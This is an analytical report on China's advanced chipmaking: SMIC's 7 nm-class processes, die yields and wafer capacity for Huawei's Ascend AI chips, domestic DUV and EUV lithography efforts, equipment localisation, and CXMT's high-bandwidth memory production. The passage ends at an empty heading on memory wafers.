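SMIC has brought three generations of 7 nm-class process into production, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that the company was shipping chips made on N+1, and TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* described an early 7 nm SMIC chip in the MinerVa Bitcoin miner. N+2 followed in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, the phone processor with which Huawei resumed making its own advanced chips. N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Huawei's newest Ascend chips also use N+3, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

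Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030 and measured its structures under an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. They calculated density from the area of two common circuit blocks, giving 60% of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40% to a circuit that stores one bit. For the processes in the table, the result varies with only two lengths:

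density ∝ 1 / (cell height × gate pitch)

Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers lay out circuits, and gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates.

| Process | Cell height (nm) | Gate pitch (nm) | Pitch of main routing layer (nm) | Density (million transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 | 63 | 42 | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 | 57 | 40 | 113.4 |
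| TSMC N6 | 240 | 57 | 40 | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 198 | 54 | 35 | 137.8 |

The N+2 density is calculated from the formula, and the other densities are Ahmad and Wagner's. N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2 and 5% denser than N6. It is denser than N6 partly because SMIC places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate instead of beside it, so each row can be shorter.

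TSMC's N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin, is about twice as dense as N+3, at 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

#### Power efficiency

The Kirin 9030 falls further behind in power efficiency than in density. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. That is 5.4 times as much work per watt, but the comparison puts Huawei at a disadvantage because any core uses more energy per operation near its top speed. At roughly equal power, the main core of Apple's M1, a chip from 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's.

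The manufacturing process accounts for only part of Huawei's gap with Apple. Huawei's fastest core does about as much per clock cycle as an Arm design from 2021, so a better process alone would not close the gap. With the move to N+3, the smallest cores became 45% more efficient at integer work, but the medium ones became 7% less efficient, and neither kind could hold its rated top speed. These results for phone cores do not transfer directly to AI chips, which have different designs. However, Huawei's Ascend AI chips on the same process also need more power for the same work than they would on a newer TSMC process.

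#### Why some sources say 5 nm and others 7 nm

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* explains that observers had to guess which node N+3 belongs to because SMIC has not published a roadmap that places it at 5 or 6 nm. People who took an N+3 chip apart mostly put the process in the 7 nm family. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled-up version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner call it SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process.

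The "5 nm" label usually refers to SMIC's target. Nikkei Asia describes N+3 as an enhanced 7 nm process that is supposed to perform like 5 nm. A flattering choice of measurement can also make N+3 look more advanced. Its finest metal layer has a smaller pitch than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, which use a much newer process. But that layer only connects transistors within a cell, so its pitch is a poor guide to the density of the whole chip.

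Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, according to Epoch AI, while Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million. The figures differ because Huawei counts transistors differently. Huawei's figure would place N+3 above TSMC's first 5 nm process, N5, which has about 138 million. On a consistent count, N+3 lies between TSMC's N6 and N5, and closer to N6.

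### Yield and the size of AI dies

How many AI dies SMIC gets from a wafer depends heavily on D, the defect density in the yield formula e^(−A×D). Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70% for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020. This gives

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

The table applies the same defect density to larger dies. It gives estimates of how many whole dies fit on a standard 300 mm wafer and how many of them work.

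| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 64 | 12% | 8 |

Each Ascend contains two logic dies, so a wafer provides enough for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Huawei made each 950 slower than a 910C, but at this defect density a wafer of 950s yields about 12.5 H100-equivalents, more than double the 5.6 from a wafer of 910Cs, before any packaging losses. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes the same approach for Chinese AI chips in general, with smaller dies to get acceptable yields and advanced packaging to join them.

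Nvidia can use much larger dies. Its B300 has two dies of nearly the maximum size, which give it about twice the logic area of an Ascend 950. The extra area accounts for a factor of about two in the B300's 6.75-fold lead in 4-bit arithmetic, and the rest comes from denser transistors, chip design, clock speed and power.

The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's yields are secret. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports a higher estimate for large dies. Morgan Stanley expected 30% of SMIC's Ascend dies to work by the end of 2025, when Huawei was still using the 665-square-millimetre design. In the formula, that implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre and a 48% yield for the smaller Ascend 950 die, or about 70 working dies per wafer instead of 50.

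The formula can also underestimate the share of chips that can be sold, because AI chips consist of many identical cores. A designer can include a few spares, switch off the faulty cores and still sell the chip. But the 70% figure is for a chip on N+2, and N+3 is harder to make. Tom's Hardware quotes the TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, who expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3, mainly because of its very fine metal lines.

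### How many advanced wafers China can make

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the forecast conservative. But in February 2026, Nikkei Asia's sources said China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 relatively advanced wafers. They said the country aimed for 100,000 within one to two years, and one said it aimed for another 500,000 by 2030.

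Part of the difference may arise because some figures reflect the machines a factory has and others the wafers it finishes. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company had bought some important tools early but might not be able to use them in 2026 because it had not yet obtained the accompanying equipment. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports his remarks and quotes estimates from the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and at least 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026. The UBS estimates are of limited use because Tom's Hardware thinks they include 22 and 28 nm processes, and UBS's wording, "combined capacity expansion", could refer to the capacity that factories add each year.

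The next table converts wafers into Ascend 950s, assuming 50 working dies per wafer, two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, the rate Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascends.

| Wafers a month | Working dies a year | Finished chips a year | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 million | 1.2 million | 0.6 million |
| 20,000 | 12 million | 4.8 million | 2.4 million |
| 60,000 | 36 million | 14.4 million | 7.2 million |
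| 100,000 | 60 million | 24 million | 12 million |

SMIC would need about 4,500 wafers a month to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. It would need about 6,400 more if it also had to make every die for the year's 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with no leftover TSMC dies. The total of about 11,000 is well within even the lowest capacity estimate, so memory limits Huawei more than logic does. But logic would become a limit if China had plenty of memory. Even if SMIC devoted all 60,000 wafers a month to Ascend 950s, Huawei would produce less than a third of Nvidia's computing power for 2026.

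Ascends also share these production lines with phone processors and other companies' AI chips. If Huawei needed 40 million phone processors a year, for example, making them would take about 10,000 wafers a month. Phone processors and Ascends together would then use slightly more than Nikkei Asia's figure of 20,000 wafers a month, but only about a third of the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expected.

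Reports of a shortage fit the lower figure better, unless yields are much worse than the table assumes. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say that SMIC's production lines limit Chinese chipmakers more immediately than their ability to design chips does. According to Nikkei Asia, central and local governments help decide who gets the capacity, with priority going to Huawei, then Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. The shortage may therefore hurt Huawei's Chinese competitors more than Huawei.

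SMIC's business results suggest strong demand but do not show how many advanced wafers it makes. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure includes older processes. In November, SMIC said it expected the supply chain for AI chips to stay tight through 2027, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026).

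#### Factories beyond SMIC

Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, because the government told it to. Hua Hong has reportedly begun 7 nm production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. At 50 working dies per wafer, 3,000 wafers a month would supply enough logic dies for about 700,000 Ascend 950s a year.

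Huawei is also building up its own factories and supporting others. Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also cite reports that the combined output of Huawei's factories could exceed SMIC's in 2026. That forecast looks too optimistic, because in February 2026 Nikkei Asia described PengXinWei, a Huawei-linked company, as a base for research and trial production, and said that another, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

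Even small factories could weaken controls that apply to named companies, because restricting SMIC alone does less to limit China's output once several manufacturers know how to run N+3. But new factories still need machines, and they will probably have low yields while their engineers learn the process.

### What N+4 and N+5 could add

SMIC can increase its transistor density further without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner outline a possible N+4 process with shorter cells and a slightly tighter gate pitch that would fit 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's N5. Epoch AI expects a similar density gain of about 20%, and thinks the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will probably be Huawei's first AI chip made on N+4.

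This step is harder than the last one because the main routing layer, at 40 nm, is already at the limit of double patterning. At 35 nm, SMIC would need quadruple patterning for that layer and possibly for the metal layer below it. The extra steps could add defects. If the defect density rose by about a fifth, from 0.26 to 0.31 per square centimetre, the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would fall from 35% to 29%. A wafer would then provide no more working transistors than on N+3, although each working chip would have more of them.

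For N+5, Ahmad and Wagner suggest moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would leave more room for signals on the front. They estimate a density of 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, about 73% of N3P's, at a much higher cost than leading manufacturers pay for similar density. TSMC plans to start production on its 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and its 1.4 nm-class process by 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay about twice as dense as SMIC through 2030, and does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Ahmad and Wagner think that after N+5, shrinking transistors with DUV becomes so unattractive that Huawei will rely more on stacking logic dies.

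## Can China build its own lithography machines and other chipmaking tools?

China makes many of the etching, coating and cleaning machines its factories need, but it is much further behind in lithography. In 2026 a state-owned company began limited production of immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer. Chinese EUV work has produced light sources and one known prototype, but no working chips. SMIC therefore still depends on machines from ASML.

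News reports often fail to distinguish between a working component, a working machine and a machine fit for mass production. A light source is one component of a lithography machine, which also needs optics, moving stages and control software to print patterns on wafers. A production machine must do this quickly and accurately on thousands of wafers, with few stoppages. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips followed only in 2019, according to the Reuters investigation carried in Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

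### China's immersion DUV machines

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group makes the new DUV machines. Two state-owned shareholders backed its creation in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has absorbed teams from SMEE, a long-established lithography company, and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. According to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), the plan is to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first buyers include SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory company CXMT.

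Reports disagree about how many machines exist. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said in July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five, while Reuters expected deliveries later in the year. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines by the end of 2026, but named Yuliangsheng as the producer. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) notes this difference. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address and engineers, so adding their figures together could count the same machines twice.

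The machines reportedly print 28 nm-class features in one exposure. With multipatterning, they could reach 7 nm and, in theory, 5 nm. So far, chipmakers are testing them on simpler chips. The table's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

| | New Chinese machines | ASML's immersion machines |
|---|---|---|
| Production per year | about 5 in 2026 | about 130 |
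| Wafers per hour | not disclosed | 330 |
| Overlay | not disclosed | 2.5 nm |
| Comparable ASML design | NXT:1950i, from 2008 | |

Overlay is the error in lining up one exposure with another. The only recent Chinese specification is 15 nm, for an older type of DUV machine that SMEE contracted in December 2025 to supply to the government. That is more than the gap between the finest metal lines on SMIC's N+3, which is about 10 nm. An immersion machine should be more accurate, but its makers have published nothing to show by how much.

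SMEE also wants to build its own immersion machines. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 90% of key components in its chip-printing machines are Chinese, and that the equipment is moving into volume production. SMEE's record is a reason for caution, since one of its shareholders announced a 28 nm machine in December 2023 and promptly deleted the post. The percentage also doesn't show how hard the remaining parts are to replace.

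Lenses and light sources are the hardest parts of a DUV machine to replace. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce cites sources who think such lenses could come from the second-hand market. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the supply of light sources. Huawei has invested in a Chinese rival, RSLaser, and in a lens maker, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics. Many critical components still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware says delays there have limited the 2026 output to about five machines.

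Even a mediocre Chinese machine could be useful if it printed the coarser layers and left ASML's machines free for the finest ones. Suppose an advanced wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, and a Chinese machine processes 100 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time. It would make about 50,000 exposures a month, enough for 840 finished wafers. Twenty such machines could supply the exposures for about 17,000 wafers a month, close to Nikkei Asia's figure for China's entire advanced output in early 2026. But the machines would need to be accurate enough for the layers they print, which no one has publicly demonstrated.

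#### When DUV production could become large

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. UBS expects China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the mid-2030s as its starting estimate for when Chinese machines will make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale.

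AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* bases its forecast on ASML's history. It treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, eight years after those machines, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with DUV three years after that. The same intervals would put a comparable Chinese machine in 2033 and commercial 7 nm production with it in 2036. A second method, which compares SMEE's history with the whole industry's, gives a range of 2032 to 2038.

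These dates are base rates, and China could move faster than ASML did. Chinese engineers can take ASML machines apart, hire people who worked on them and skip approaches that failed. They also have generous state funding and increasingly capable AI to help with software and simulation. But ASML had world-leading suppliers and worked closely with TSMC, while Chinese factories have usually avoided domestic lithography machines when they could buy ASML's.

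The forecast predates the July reports about Aishengna, but it already reflected Yuliangsheng's aim to start mass production as early as 2027. The new machines are therefore only modest evidence for an earlier date. Steady use on 7 nm wafers at SMIC would be much stronger evidence.

### The ASML machines already in China

All of China's advanced chip production currently depends on its installed ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If Aishengna meets its targets for 2026 and 2027, its 25 machines will equal about 14% of that number, and each will probably do less work than an imported one.

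Lithography machines need regular maintenance because lasers and other parts wear out and the alignment systems need recalibration. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades worldwide in 2025, according to Sacra's *EUV power drives ASML vulnerabilities*, although that figure also includes EUV machines.

Losing ASML's support would probably reduce Chinese output gradually. Factories could use their spare parts and strip some machines to repair others, but stoppages would get longer. If a machine ran 70% of the time instead of 90%, it would make 22% fewer exposures. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban servicing for several leading Chinese chipmakers. Some factories are already preparing by using independent engineers and grey-market parts.

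China's share of ASML's system sales also fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and TrendForce gives 14% for the second quarter of 2026. Export restrictions and heavy earlier purchases are probably the main reasons, since there are too few Chinese-made machines to account for much of the fall. Some Chinese factories can still import ASML's NXT:1980Di if the Dutch government approves.

### How an EUV machine turns tin into a pattern

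Air and glass absorb light at 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML's version works as follows:

1. A generator sends tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber, and a powerful carbon dioxide laser hits about 50,000 of them a second. The droplets and laser pulses must meet at exactly the right moment.
2. The laser turns the tin into plasma at around 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light. It also throws out debris that can dirty the nearest mirror.
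3. A large mirror collects the light, and others direct it onto the mask, which in an EUV machine is itself a mirror.
4. More mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. They must be almost perfectly smooth, and Zeiss takes months to make them.
5. The light changes the photoresist, a coating on the wafer, while a stage moves the wafer with nanometre accuracy.

Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light that hits it. If the light reflects off ten mirrors and the mask on its way to the wafer, only about 2% (0.7¹¹) arrives, so a 600-watt source would deliver about 12 watts. A weaker source or less reflective mirrors would leave even less light for printing.

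### What a 15-watt source could print

In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up with origins at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source that produces about 15 watts. The company claims that 90% of it is Chinese. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) says the source is three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

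ASML's EUV light sources produced 1 watt in a 2010 prototype and 250 watts when volume production began in 2018, according to Sacra. Its strongest industrial source now produces 600 watts, and it has reached 1,000 watts in a proof of concept (van Gerven, 2026). Langdao's source has 6% of the power of ASML's 2018 source and 2.5% of the power of its 600-watt source.

Two figures from ASML make it possible to estimate what this means for production. Its machines process about 220 wafers an hour at 600 watts, and it expects about 330 at 1,000 watts by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026). The time for each wafer consists of a fixed part, for handling and movement, and an exposure time that shrinks as power rises. Fitting this relationship to ASML's two figures gives

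seconds per wafer ≈ 2.7 + 8,200 / P

where P is the source power in watts.

| Source | Power (watts) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Langdao, 2026 | 15 | about 7 |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 | about 100 |
| ASML, 2026 | 600 | 220 |
| ASML, planned by 2030 | 1,000 | 330 |

The figures for 15 and 250 watts are rough estimates for a machine otherwise like ASML's current one. Part of the increase by 2030 may come from faster stages instead of brighter light, which would change the fixed time. Scaling today's 220 wafers an hour in proportion to power gives a similar result for Langdao, 5.5 an hour. Each wafer also needs many exposures. With 15 EUV layers, a 15-watt machine would take more than two hours per finished wafer and would make about 300 a month if it never stopped.

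Tom's Hardware says a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, more than Langdao's source, by using an electrical discharge to help create the plasma. At that power, the formula gives about 43 wafers an hour. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* gave a much less favorable assessment of China's discharge source in 2025. It described the design as 15-year-old Western technology with about a twentieth of the power, and said that only one EUV machine of this type had ever reached a customer, in 2011. The two accounts may measure power at different points in the system or at different dates.

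Another Chinese team, led by ASML's former head of light source technology, Lin Nan, uses a solid-state laser to produce EUV light. Its source converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with the roughly 5.5% needed for commercial use. A less efficient source needs a more powerful laser to produce the same amount of light, which creates more heat.

None of these groups has shown a complete machine built around its light source. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, compares their work with that of Esol, a Korean company that has made EUV light by its own method and printed a pattern. He thinks Esol's result matters little for commercial production. He suggests in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions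 are pointless.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

China's most advanced known EUV project is a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' sources, a team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It generates EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025.

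China's prototype EUV machine lags behind ASML's mainly because the team has struggled to get mirrors like those from Zeiss. A research institute in Changchun found a way to feed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work. Other parts come from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, and the prototype reportedly contains restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Such parts are useful for research but would be a poor basis for making dozens of machines a year.

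The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer. Langdao's newer light source is a separate component with no known connection to the Shenzhen machine.

A working chip in 2028 or 2030 would still leave China far from commercial production. The AI Futures Project compares the prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV for commercial 5 nm chips. If China took as long, it would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039. UBS also thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, which is compatible with both views because ASML's machines were arguably pre-commercial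 for 13 years.

Chinese researchers are also exploring alternatives to ASML's design. Tsinghua University wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, but this remains an academic project. The Xizhi machine draws patterns directly with an electron beam and needs no mask. Advanced chipmaking needs high throughput as well as precision, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* from the US think tank CSIS. Electron beams are precise, but drawing a whole wafer with one takes too long for mass production.

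### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese companies are much more competitive in the tools that process a wafer before and after lithography. Figures from China's semiconductor industry association, reported by Tom's Hardware, give the domestic share of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025:

| Type of equipment | Domestic share |
|---|---|
| All equipment | 35% |
| Etching and thin-film deposition | more than 40% |
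| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |

The overall share was about 10% three years earlier, and the 2025 result beat Beijing's 30% target. Since the end of 2025, factories that add capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. These shares cover only new purchases, so foreign machines make up a larger share of the equipment already in factories. They also combine equipment for old and advanced processes. Most of the Chinese lithography machines are for older chips or packaging, so the 18% greatly overstates China's independence at 7 nm.

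Naura, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning equipment, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025. It overtook the American company KLA, but KLA specialises in inspection, where Chinese suppliers are weaker. AMEC, best known for etching machines, increased both revenue and profit by more than 30% that year. The two companies' strengths suit SMIC, which makes advanced chips by multipatterning, a method that needs many rounds of deposition and etching.

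Inspection tools are harder to replace because they must find tiny defects across a whole wafer without slowing production. SiCarrier, the Huawei-linked company affiliated with Yuliangsheng, is trying to enter this market and several others. In March 2025 it presented around 30 tools, covering etching, deposition, measurement and testing, and it has reportedly received more than 10 billion yuan in orders. The orders show demand for Chinese alternatives, but regular use on advanced production lines would be stronger evidence of quality.

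Memory factories may be the first to run mainly on Chinese equipment. YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, got about half of its equipment from US suppliers before the 2022 restrictions, and TrendForce says it is now moving towards factories with mostly domestic tools. Flash memory is better suited to this shift because manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking more layers, which relies more on etching and deposition than on the finest lithography.

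A larger home market will help these companies pay for research. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to rise from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. If Chinese suppliers' share of that spending rose from 35% to 50% over the same period, their sales would almost double, from about $15.5 billion to $30 billion.

Despite the sales figures, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design software company Empyrean called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" in March 2026. One proposed target for the five-year plan to 2030 is to trial a 7 nm production line that uses only Chinese equipment. SMIC has made 7 nm chips for years, so the target shows how much its current production depends on foreign tools.

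### Photoresist and design software

Photoresist is among the weakest parts of the Chinese supply chain. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market for the kinds used in DUV lithography, according to the AI Futures Project, and have barely begun research on EUV versions. Japanese companies are the main suppliers. A factory can keep using an imported machine for years, but it uses up photoresist with every exposure and cannot store it indefinitely. Losing access to imported photoresist could therefore stop production sooner than losing ASML's repair service.

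Engineers use design software to arrange billions of transistors on a chip and check that a factory can manufacture the design. Software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens has long been the industry standard. Empyrean is one of China's main alternatives, and the government is directing more of its $47.5 billion chip investment fund towards design software and lithography.

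There is less public evidence of China's progress in design software than in chipmaking machines. Huawei has kept designing new phone and AI chips despite years of US restrictions, so it clearly has software good enough to design for SMIC's processes. Outsiders cannot tell from the chips how much of that software is Chinese, or whether Huawei still relies on older versions of foreign software.

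## Can China make enough high-bandwidth memory?

China can make HBM, but in 2026 it makes far too little for its own AI chip designers. Early in the year, China was making roughly 20,000 advanced logic wafers a month, enough to supply dies for 4.8 million Ascend 950s a year if the factories made nothing else. Epoch AI expects China to make enough HBM for only 240,000 of these chips, and Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out in 2026.

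China has plenty of experience making ordinary memory. CXMT earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Turning DRAM into the fast, reliable stacks used in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell almost all of the world's HBM, and export controls stop them from supplying the better kinds to China.

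### How a factory builds a stack

HBM differs from ordinary DRAM mainly in the vertical connections that run through each die. Production takes five broad steps:

1. The factory makes the DRAM dies, etches deep holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. Engineers call these connections through-silicon vias.
2. It glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hair.
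3. It tests the dies, cuts the wafer apart and throws away the faulty ones.
4. It places eight or 12 good dies on top of a base die, which communicates with the processor, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps.
5. It tests the finished stack, which then goes to a packaging plant to sit beside the logic dies.

Each step can cause losses. A badly filled hole can break a connection, thin silicon can crack or warp, and a warped die may not touch all the bumps beneath it. Factories must test dies before stacking them because one bad die can ruin the others in its stack. If only 30% of the dies worked and the factory stacked them untested, fewer than one in 10,000 eight-die stacks would contain only working dies.

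Taller stacks are harder to make, even from good dies. If the factory attaches each layer correctly 95.6% of the time, about 70% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 58% of 12-layer stacks do. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to mass-produce eight-layer stacks, so it assumes that Huawei's 2026 chips use the 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950DT instead of the 144-gigabyte one.

Observers disagree about which part of making high-bandwidth memory is hardest for China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that slow assembly, bonding failures and warping could limit supply even if the DRAM dies are good enough. The site's earlier article *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* considers assembling a stack easier than making DRAM on a 10 nm-class process. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover the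 tools that fill the vertical holes and some of those that etch them, but not the tools for cutting wafers or gluing them to carriers.

#### Where CXMT loses its dies

The yields of wafer processing and stacking multiply:

overall yield = share of dies that work × share of stacks that work

Reuters' sources put CXMT's overall yield at 20% to 30% in October 2026, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Reuters did not report how the losses divide between wafer processing and stacking. An overall yield of about 21%, near the bottom of the range, could equally have come from yields of 30% in wafer processing and 70% in stacking, or 80% in wafer processing and 26% in stacking.

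Citigroup estimated CXMT's yield on DDR5, the standard memory in new computers, at about 80%, up from 50% when production began, according to AleksandarK's *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips*. HBM dies are harder to make, so their yield is probably lower, but nobody outside the company knows by how much. The size of that gap affects how quickly CXMT can improve, because it can fix many stacking problems through practice with tools it can still buy, while problems with the dies may require equipment that export controls restrict.

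### CXMT's move from samples to production

CXMT started with HBM2, several generations behind its rivals, and later generations took longer than China's chip designers had hoped. In 2026, Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* described a delay to Chinese HBM3 that could force Huawei to find other suppliers or postpone products. Then, at the end of August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, a trial stage in which specifications can still change.

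On 28 October, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production within two months despite poor yields, because Chinese chip designers could not get enough memory. CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and one modified to improve yield. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were already testing the memory with their processors and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

The newest estimates are more favourable. Morgan Stanley said on 5 December that CXMT had begun mass production in November at a yield of about 40% and aimed for 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) also reports a Nomura estimate from two days earlier of only about 25% after final testing. The two estimates may refer to different stages of production. Both would be right if 40% of the stacks survived assembly and 62% of those passed the final test.

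Even a 25% yield would not be unusual for a new product. *중 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024, although neither company publishes its figures. But both had already mass-produced HBM3 and had better equipment, so CXMT may not improve as fast.

"Mass production" is also a poor guide to quantity. Downing (2026) still judged on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. CXMT could have started commercial production that month and still have had very little to sell.

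#### Speed compared with foreign memory

One of Reuters' sources said that in tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Under the industry standard, an HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, or about 1,230 gigabytes a second in total. Standard HBM3 carries 6.4 billion bits a second per connection, or about 820 gigabytes a second in total.

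The Ascend 950DT has four memory stacks and a promised bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Four stacks at the standard HBM3 speed would provide only 3.3 terabytes a second, about 18% too little. CXMT's memory therefore has to be faster than standard HBM3 to meet the chip's specification.

It is also unclear whether Huawei will use this memory. Huawei has given the 950DT's memory its own brand name and, Downing notes, has not named a supplier. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) predicts that CXMT will make standard HBM3E for many customers while Huawei uses a separate, custom design for its Ascend chips. CXMT could still be making Huawei's dies, but success with one product would not guarantee success with the other.

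When the first commercial Chinese HBM3E arrived, the leading suppliers were already one generation ahead in production and preparing another. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026, and by the end of June its next generation, HBM4E, had passed 70% in reliability tests, according to 许 in *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段*.

### The competition for memory wafers

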